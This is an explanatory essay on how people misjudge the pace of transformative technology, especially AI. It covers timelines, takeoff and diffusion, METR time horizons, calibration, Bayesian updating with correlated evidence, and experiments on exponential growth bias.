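# Biased intuitions about the speed of transformative technological change, and how to correct them

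## What it means to misjudge the speed of change

People often misjudge how fast a technology will change the world, and some of their errors consistently run in the same direction. Psychologists study these biases in the laboratory, and forecasters study them by comparing old predictions with what happened. These biases matter most for transformative change, which alters how people live and produce as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because many researchers expect AI to bring change on that scale and disagree by decades about when.

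Suppose Ruth and Omar are equally certain about what the world will look like in ten years. Ruth expects it to look much like today's, with AI as one more useful product and the richest economies still growing at about 2% a year. Omar expects AI to be doing nearly all work by then, and a century of technological progress to have happened within the decade. People do hold both views. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes some people who see human-level AI as the next invention that keeps growth at 2% a little longer, and others who expect something like first contact with an "unfathomably advanced alien species". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists a century of progress in a decade among the ideas that many people in AI safety now share.

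At 2% a year, an economy grows by 22% in ten years, so that is the growth Ruth expects over the decade. If a century of progress is worth a century of growth at the old rate, Omar expects output to multiply by about 7.2 in the same ten years. That requires growth of 22% every year, roughly ten times the normal rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, gives a tenfold acceleration of growth as one common working definition of transformative AI.

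Ruth and Omar may still agree about a lot. Williams notes that each of the bold claims about AI combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Ruth could accept that machines will one day do most work and still think Omar is badly wrong about the next ten years.

### Arrival, pace and diffusion

Their quarrel runs together three questions: when a capability arrives, how fast it then improves, and how fast it spreads.

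A timeline is a forecast of when a named capability or event will arrive, and it is only as clear as the definition of that capability or event. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that publishes AI scenarios, gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for that work. This definition is specific enough that people can disagree about the date while agreeing on what is being forecast. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has a looser definition. It usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though some writers require much more and some require less.

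Pace is how much a capability, or its use, changes per unit of time. In debates about AI the usual word is "takeoff", and writers disagree about what it should measure. Sarma and colleagues contrast two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth and defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a third measure, which is how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human rate, each calendar year brings once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She says the people least worried about AI often expect this number to be close to one, even when they expect AGI very soon.

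Diffusion is the spread of a working technology into ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns those methods into products, and people's decisions to adopt the products. They argue that these stages happen on different timescales and that AI's economic effects will take decades.

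So a person can expect early arrival and slow spread without contradiction. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues observe, because they are predicting different things. Medicine is one field where AI could arrive early and spread slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it may well speed up drug discovery. But a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. The usual historical example is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power.

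The questions are separable, but their answers may depend on one another. Software can reach users almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million of them within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own adoption by redesigning the trials or the factory. Omar would press Ruth on this point, and she would reply that signing up for a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a hospital around one. They would then disagree about whether a more capable AI would remove the bottlenecks or still be held up by them. People can also appear to disagree because they define "AGI" differently. Cotra suspects that people with the shortest timelines often have a less capable system in mind. Transformation will seem to take longer after "AGI" arrives if the term refers to a less capable system.

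### Measuring the pace

Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is the natural measure of pace for anything that grows at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/T in t months. Ruth's economy doubles in about 35 years and Omar's in about three and a half.

For AI systems, the quantity in question is often the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the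 human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Time horizons are easy to misread, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* devotes much of its length to correcting the misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success is also not 50% on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Horizons can be much shorter outside software. METR (2026) estimates that they are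 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A time horizon therefore measures capability in one family of tasks and does not measure diffusion.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that illustrates these terms. In January 2026, the best system measured had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year. Two doublings would give 20 hours by the end of the year, so the old trend pointed to somewhat less. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up and raised her median, the figure she thought as likely to be too low as too high, to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, and her 80th was about 40.

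Her suspicion about the trend matters more than it may seem. Kwa, West and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, while Williams, citing METR's later figures, gives three to four months since 2024. Over 28 months, the horizon grows 16-fold if it doubles every seven months and 256-fold if it doubles every three and a half. The measurements are also rough. METR gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for the newest systems, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

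### Ways of being wrong

Suppose a technology takes 20 years from its invention to reach most homes, and two panels of five people try to guess that figure. The first panel guesses 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 years, and the second guesses 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34. The typical miss is about ten years in both panels, but the errors are of different kinds. Bias is error that tends in one direction across many judgments, and the first panel has a bias of ten years. The second panel's error is all scatter, which has no consistent direction. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 100 + 2 for the first panel and 0 + 98 for the second.

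The two kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging the scattered answers gives the correct answer, 20, but averaging the clustered answers gives one that is still ten years off. Someone who knew about the lean could correct it by subtracting ten years from each clustered answer. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition of cognitive bias that also emphasizes consistent error: the mind "reliably produces representations that are systematically distorted". A single bad guess is therefore not a bias, however large the error.

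Ruth and Omar say how certain they are instead of giving dates, so their forecasts have to be graded differently. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 90% on each of ten questions, about nine of the events should occur. Suppose only seven do. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, measures the mismatch. For each question, it takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Each of the seven events that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the three that did not scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The average is 0.25, the same as if the forecaster had said 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21.

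A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If half the events in a set happen, someone who assigns 50% to every event is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A more useful forecaster assigns 80% to ten events, of which eight happen, and 20% to ten others, of which two happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first (lower is better).

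Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours runs from her 20th percentile to her 80th, so she gives it a 60% chance of containing the answer. One case isn't enough to judge whether her ranges are too narrow, but a hundred would be. About 60 should contain the truth, and if only 35 do, she is overprecise. The misses may fall evenly above and below, so overprecision need not make change look slower or faster. Ruth and Omar could both be overprecise. Suppose the evidence justifies a 50% chance of transformative change within ten years, but Ruth says 2% and Omar says 98%. One of them will, by luck, get a nearly perfect Brier score and the other a very bad one, but before the outcome each should expect a score of 0.48, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%.

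Ruth and Omar also tend to reason from different evidence. Ruth takes what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the outside view, forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. These cases are her reference class. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies had transformed daily life within ten years, she would start with a probability of 15%. Omar takes the inside view and reasons from the details of this case, such as what AI can already do and how it might speed up its own development. A forecaster can combine the views by starting with the outside view's probability and adjusting it for the details using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

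The hard part is choosing the reference class. AI resembles both factory electrification, which belongs to a class of changes that take decades, and ChatGPT, which belongs to a class that take weeks. For an AI milestone, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest looking at the share of similar earlier attempts that succeeded and at the success rate of the steps along the way. This is sensible advice, but the forecaster still has to decide which attempts are similar. The outside view is also not always the cautious one. If Omar took as his reference class past forecasts that simply extended a steady trend in computing, his outside view might be as bold as his inside view.

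### Why the main forecast is hard to grade

To show that forecasters are biased, a researcher needs many judgments and the right answer to each. Transformative change from AI will provide at most one answer, and it hasn't yet. If Ruth had given the change a 10% chance and it came, she could fairly reply that events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Asking a thousand people helps less than it might seem, because they are all forecasting the same outcome. If the change comes in 2031, everyone who said 2045 will be wrong, but a researcher couldn't tell from that error alone whether they shared a bias or whether no sensible forecaster would have expected the change so soon.

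Judging forecasts before the event happens also distorts the result, because only the dates that were too early can be proved wrong by then. The members of the scattered panel guessed 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34 years. In year 15, the first two guesses have failed, and the other three cannot have failed yet. An observer who counted the failures would conclude that the panel expected the event too soon, although its average guess is exactly right.

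Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". When a prediction comes true because people worked to meet it, its success is weak evidence that the forecaster was unbiased.

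Evidence about bias has to come from elsewhere. Laboratory experiments, in which the experimenter knows the right answer, can show that people err in a particular direction and why, though on problems far smaller than the future of an economy. Smaller forecasts that have resolved, including a growing number about AI, can show whether people make similar errors about real technologies a few years ahead. It is uncertain whether such findings carry over to forecasts of transformative change. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, have shown skill at forecasting but mostly lack expertise in AI, while most AI researchers have that expertise but no demonstrated forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other in forecasts about AGI.

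If a person's forecasts are inconsistent, we can tell that at least one is wrong before the outcome is known, but not which one. Suppose a person gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035 and a 40% chance that AGI will be running most large companies by the same year. AGI can't run companies unless it exists, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. The person may have underestimated the chance that AGI arrives by then or overestimated how quickly companies would adopt it.

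## How far a reason should move a forecast

Ruth and Omar could each make their forecasts fully consistent and still respond badly to news. Suppose a new AI system completes much longer tasks than the last one. Omar becomes nearly certain that progress has sped up, and Ruth barely changes her mind. Calling either response biased requires a standard for how much the news should have changed their minds, which Bayes' rule provides.

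### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. When there are two competing hypotheses, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* emphasizes that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. If a striking demonstration was equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same. So Omar has to check how well the news fits both his view and Ruth's.

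A capability might double every seven months or every four. These numbers simplify real estimates. Seven months matches the long-run trend in AI time horizons, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Two forecasters at AI Futures cut their median estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

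Suppose a forecaster gives the two trends even odds. Over six months, the slow trend multiplies the capability by 2^(6/7), or 1.81, and the fast trend by 2^(6/4), or 2.83. A measurement then shows that the capability grew by a factor of 2.83, matching the fast trend.

How much this should count depends on how noisy the measurement is. Growth multiplies, so it is easier to use natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.4 in these units, so that a typical reading is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. About 95% of readings would then fall within a factor of 2.2 of the true value, which is realistic because it is similar to METR's error bars.

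The two predictions are 0.594 and 1.040 in logarithms, a gap of 0.446, or 1.11 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reading z standard deviations from the centre is e^(−z²/2) times as probable as one at the centre. Here that factor is 0.54, so this reading is a little over half as probable under the slow trend as under the fast one. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.54, or about 1.86. The new odds are therefore 1.86 to 1 for the fast trend, a probability of 1.86/2.86, or 65%.

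So a reading that exactly matches the fast prediction still leaves a 35% chance that the trend is slow. A reading of 1.81 would have lowered the probability of the fast trend to 35%. A reading of 2.26, midway between the two predictions on a log scale, should not have changed the forecaster's probabilities at all, though 2.26-fold growth in six months might well have impressed Omar.

More readings strengthen the evidence quickly if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Four readings of 2.83 give a ratio of 1.86 to the fourth power, or about 12. Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%. The four readings needn't agree exactly, since only the average of their logarithms matters. Waiting can strengthen the evidence as much. Over a full year, the gap between the predictions doubles, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which grows with the square of the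 gap, quadruples. One reading that matched the fast prediction after a year, with the same scatter, would also give a ratio of about 12.

### A forecast with two peaks

Over that year, the slow trend multiplies the capability by 3.3 and the fast one by 8. If the two trends are equally likely, the average is 5.6, and a forecaster who has to give one number might well give that.

A single figure of 5.6 is a poor summary, because neither trend leads to it. If the slow trend is right, 5.6 is about 70% too high, and if the fast trend is right, it is about 30% too low. A range of 4.5 to 7 is worse, because it sounds cautious but excludes both possible outcomes. The median can change sharply on very little evidence. If a forecaster moves from 49% to 51% on the fast trend, the median jumps from 3.3 to 8. A better summary gives both outcomes with their probabilities, which after the first reading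 are 65% for eightfold growth and 35% for 3.3-fold growth.

Real forecasts rarely have two sharp peaks, but a single number can still misrepresent them. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, about four years away when Ord wrote, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that most people would take "four years" to mean something like three to five. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% to everything later. By Kokotajlo's forecast, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would probably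 be planning for the wrong one.

### When reasons overlap

The 92% figure assumed that the errors in the readings were independent. Measuring four different AI systems doesn't guarantee this, because a common cause of error could push all the readings the same way whichever trend was true. Readings that all run high because the trend really is fast don't violate the assumption.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such cause, a statistical mistake in METR's own work. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Suppose each of the four readings compared a recent system with an old one, and the mistake had inflated only the recent figure, by enough that the correction lowered it by the full 20%. Each reading of 2.83 would then fall to 2.26, the value that favours neither trend, and all four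 would stop being evidence for the fast trend.

Readings that partly overlap count for more than one reading but less than four. Suppose the errors of the four readings correlate at 0.5, so that half the variance of each error comes from a shared cause. The error of one reading has a variance of 0.4², or 0.16. If the four readings were independent, their average would have a quarter of that, 0.04. With the correlation, the variance is 2.5 times as large, 0.10, because averaging reduces the separate errors but not the shared one. The four readings are therefore worth 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. Raising 1.86 to the power 1.6 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and a probability of 73%.

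Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the general formula for experts of equal quality. If the correlation between each pair is ρ, N of them are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. As N grows, this rises toward 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, so even a thousand readings like the first would take the forecaster only to 78%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found such limits to be "remarkably low".

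Forecasts by AI systems overlap a great deal. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kahn's formula, three sources correlated at 0.77 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The 0.77 probably overstates the overlap, because Spiro measured error as the gap between forecast and outcome, and a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. Still, a person who asks three chatbots about the pace of AI and gets three similar answers has learned much less than they would from three independent forecasts.

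The same discount applies to people who talk to one another. Suppose ten acquaintances tell Ruth that AGI will arrive by 2030, and eight of them are repeating one forecaster they admire. She has heard roughly three independent opinions, or fewer if the other two learned the subject from the same essays. She can only correct for this if people tell her where their numbers came from. Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends doing so, and gives example statements in which speakers name the person they defer to or admit that they have no independent view. A commenter on Ord's essay quotes probabilities close to the ones they reached without deferring to others, to avoid contributing to a "deference cascade".

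### Two weak signals of a rare event

Independent reasons can also add up to far more than people expect. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) gives a medical example. One newborn in a hundred has a certain genetic trait. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests' errors are independent. If a baby tests positive on both, how likely is it to have the trait?

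The answer is 98.3%. The starting odds are 1 to 99. A positive on test A alone raises them to 70 to 30, so its likelihood ratio must be 231. A positive on test B alone raises them to 20 to 80, so its ratio must be nearly 25. That makes it evidence for the trait, even though 20% sounds like evidence against it. Multiplying 1/99 by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1.

This result depends on the starting point. If 20% of newborns had the trait, a positive on test B would leave the probability at 20%, so it would be no evidence and the answer would be 70%. The two percentages alone cannot determine the answer, because they only give the probability after each positive test, and a signal's strength depends on how far it moved the odds.

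Piccione and Rubinstein put three versions of the problem to students in New York and East Anglia, describing the trait or its equivalent as very rare. Of the 90-odd people who answered each version, between 1% and 3% came close to the right answer. Only about a fifth gave a figure above the higher of the two percentages. Many averaged the two percentages, which gives 45%. The students weren't paid for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein meant the survey to show that such shortcuts are common, not to measure how common. The results fit a wider pattern. Benjamin (2018) reports in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* that people tend to give too little weight both to new signals and to their starting probabilities.

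Averaging forecasts is close to right when the sources are near-duplicates. In an example from Kahn, two slightly overconfident experts give 70% and 80% for an event with a prior probability of 50%. If their errors correlate at 0.95, the combined probability should be 76%, but if their errors are independent, it should be 88%, higher than either expert's figure.

How much two arguments overlap can make a large difference to a sceptic about rapid change. Suppose Ruth starts at 2% and meets two arguments, each of which would raise her to 10% by itself. If they are independent, together they should raise her to 38%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, Kahn's formula gives 16%, and if the second only restates the first, she should stay at 10%. She might reasonably find neither argument convincing by itself and still be wrong to dismiss the two together. Omar can't claim the 38% until he has shown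 that the second argument would still hold if the first were wrong.

### What a forecaster should expect to believe later

Bayes' rule also requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to reach each one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The forecaster who reached 65% can check this before the next six-month reading. Suppose she will learn only whether the reading is above or below 2.26. The probability that it is above is 71% if the trend is fast and 29% if it is slow. Her forecast therefore has a 56% chance of rising to 82% and a 44% chance of falling to 43%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 65%. Her confidence is more likely to rise than to fall, but a fall would be larger.

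If a forecaster could foresee that her average future view would be 80%, she would have a reason to move to 80% now. She may already know of evidence that she hasn't taken into account, or she may expect something other than evidence to move her. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people's political opinions often change in directions they could have predicted, because people sort themselves into like-minded groups. Suppose Omar is about to join a company where nearly everyone expects AGI within three years, and he knows that he will come to agree. If he expects to hear better arguments there, he should already be moving towards that view, but if he expects social pressure to change his mind, he should distrust the change when it comes.

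If the absence of some evidence would lower a probability, its presence must raise it. AI Futures applies this reasoning to the views of researchers at AI companies. If none of them expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that date, so the fact that some do is at least weak evidence for it. The evidence is weaker the more likely it was that some researchers would be optimistic even if the date were wrong. Suppose there was a 95% chance of finding such researchers if the date is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Finding them would raise a probability of 50% only to 54%, while finding none would have cut it to 20%.

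In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast with probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average. Their fictional forecaster Abigail puts a Republican victory at 35%, then 54%, 78% and 44%. Her forecast moves a lot, yet she ends up slightly less certain than she began. One such run could be bad luck, but if it happened regularly, it would show that she overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. Among more than 3,000 real forecasters of geopolitical events, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%.

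The test requires probabilities, but people usually report AI timelines as median dates, which can drift predictably without any error. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. Her median is about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI will push that date back by a year, and she can predict the next delay with 90% confidence. Her probability that AGI arrives within ten years of her first forecast still obeys the rule. It starts at 65%, and a year later it will be 61% if AGI hasn't arrived and 100% if it has. Weighted at 90% and 10%, those average 65%. Critics who see a forecaster's date slip year after year therefore need to check her probabilities before concluding that she is biased.

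### What the rule leaves open

Bayes' rule does not supply the starting odds. Ruth could give the fast trend a 10% chance before any readings come in, Omar could give it 90%, and both could then follow the rule perfectly.

| Evidence for the fast trend | Likelihood ratio | From 10% (Ruth) | From 50% | From 90% (Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1.86 | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| Four readings, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% | 96% |
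| Four independent readings | 12 | 57% | 92% | 99% |

After four independent readings, Ruth thinks the fast trend is more likely than not. With correlated readings, she and the other person remain 73 points apart, though both have responded to the evidence correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that starting odds are often too vague for a single figure and suggests using a range, which strong evidence can narrow. When the evidence is weak or overlapping, most of the disagreement comes from the starting odds, which people usually defend by pointing to a reference class.

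The rule also compares only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the forecaster had included a third trend, doubling every three months, and given each of the three an equal chance. The same reading of 2.83 would then put the four-month trend at 45%, the three-month trend at 31% and the seven-month trend at 24%. The four-month trend would still be 1.86 times as likely as the seven-month trend, but its probability would have fallen from 65% to 45%. A probability calculated from an incomplete list is therefore an upper limit, since adding another hypothesis can lower it.

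Some of the missing hypotheses are about how progress is measured. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who considers only "fast" and "slow" progress will overlook the change in tasks and attribute the whole difference to AI.

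## Experiments on compounding growth

Even with a perfect measure of progress, a forecaster must extrapolate the trend, and people do this badly when growth compounds. An index stands at 3 in 1971, 7 in 1972, 20 in 1973, 55 in 1974 and 148 in 1975. Readers can test their intuition by guessing, without calculating, where it will stand in 1980 if it keeps growing in the same way.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge compounding growth as if it were nearly a straight line, and it leads most people to guess far too low. In an example from Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, an index grows about 2.7-fold each year and has reached 148. Five more years at that rate bring it to 22,026. Adding 93 a year, the size of the latest increase, would give only 613.

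### Extending a series by eye

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the founding experiments in 1975. They showed people tables or graphs of growing series, such as pollution figures, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the results with a simple formula. People applied a constant growth factor, but their exponent was typically less than a fifth of the true one. With an exponent of exactly a fifth, someone continuing the index above would reach 403 in 1980, a level the real series passes in 1976.

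The economists Stango and Zinman, who studied the bias in household finance, use a one-number version of this measure, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out alongside its rivals:

believed value = starting value × (1 + growth rate)^(β × time)

A person with a β of 1 is accurate, and a lower β means more bias. The economists Levy and Tasoff instead treat a person's belief as a weighted average of the true curve and a straight line.

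Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 work flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. The case for the bias doesn't depend on that work, though, because the pandemic also prompted several new experiments.

### Guessing the spread of a virus

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth without underestimating the number of cases throughout. Expecting the virus to slow down soon can't explain this, because the question was about the past, but patchy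 memory of the news might explain some of it. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which suggests that attitudes to the virus affected the answers, in addition to errors in arithmetic.

The same month, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a problem with a known answer. A country has 974 cases of a disease. Cases grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if the country takes precautions. Some students saw these growth rates, and others saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. The researchers asked the students not to use calculators. In the table, "biased" means that the answer understated the growth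 or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | True answer | Growth rate: median | Growth rate: biased | Doubling time: median | Doubling time: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 42% | 30 | 21% |
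| Days to 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 54% | 80 | 28% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 44% | 50 | 36% |

People answered much more accurately when growth was described by doubling times instead of growth rates. For fast growth, the median answer implies a β of 0.39 with growth rates and 0.80 with doubling times. This may be partly because doubling times make the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which multiply any starting number by about a thousand. The size of the bias also depends on the formula used to measure it. By Levy and Tasoff's measure, an answer of 15,000 implies less than 1% of the weight is on the true curve, because a straight line would give about 8,600.

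Asking for a time instead of a quantity helped even more. The median answer of 30 days was correct. That could be partly luck, since a month is a natural guess, but the medians for slow growth were also close to the right answer. A person with a β of 0.39 should expect the millionth case after 76 days, more than twice the median answer, so people don't seem to apply the same distortion to every question. Estimating a timeline means answering the easier form of question, "how long until?", whereas Ruth has to answer the harder form to picture the world in ten years.

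The students did worst when they had to compare two growth rates. When shown growth rates, the median student thought the precautions would prevent 8,600 cases, less than 1% of the true number. People have to make the same kind of comparison when they dispute whether AI time horizons double every seven months or every four.

The students knew about the bias but still showed it. Among those asked for a number of cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but most of these students had guessed too low themselves.

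### Other ways of showing growth

Breaking the problem into steps also helps. Lammers and colleagues told another group of Americans the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated it directly. In a different group, a three-sentence warning about the bias corrected only part of the error in guesses about the recent past.

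The choice between numbers and graphs matters less. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people from 43 countries three weeks of real case counts from unnamed countries and offered small bonuses for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. On a logarithmic scale, the median forecast missed 42% of the growth to the fourth week and 46% of the growth to the fifth, which corresponds to a β of a little over 0.5. Showing the past counts as numbers instead of a graph reduced the average bias by about a quarter for the fourth week (from 0.47 to 0.35) and about a fifth for the fifth week (from 0.51 to 0.40).

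On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, forecasts were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day, but too low for the faster ones. Volunteers underestimated most when a linear axis extended far above the current number of cases, which made the early growth look flat.

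Logarithmic axes can lead people to overestimate growth instead of underestimating it. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 Lithuanian students one of two graphs of the same invented outbreaks. When asked which of two other countries the Czech outbreak would come to resemble, 96% of the students with the logarithmic graph chose correctly, compared with 60% of those with the ordinary one. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic graph, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. When students had to forecast a number, they guessed too low from the ordinary graph and too high from the logarithmic one. Two slides of explanation helped, especially for computer science students. Their average forecast from the ordinary graph rose from 414 to 615, while language students' rose from 282 to 406. The correct answer was 640.

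An older remedy is to invert the series so that growth appears as decline. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when a series fell exponentially than when it rose, although only about a quarter of those who saw the falling series as numbers gave correct answers. For computing, this would mean showing the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

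### When the growing quantity is a technology

These experiments asked about pollution, diseases or abstract series, not about technologies. When Nathan Meikle wrote his dissertation at the University of Utah, he knew of no earlier research on the bias in judgments of technological progress. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, asked 213 Americans in September 2017 when computers or robots would manage various tasks. By Meikle's account, AI had already done four of them, including beating a professional poker player and identifying types of cancer. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people said "never". This shows that people didn't know about recent progress, but not that they misjudged a growth curve. Someone who had never heard about the poker match could make the mistake without extrapolating anything.

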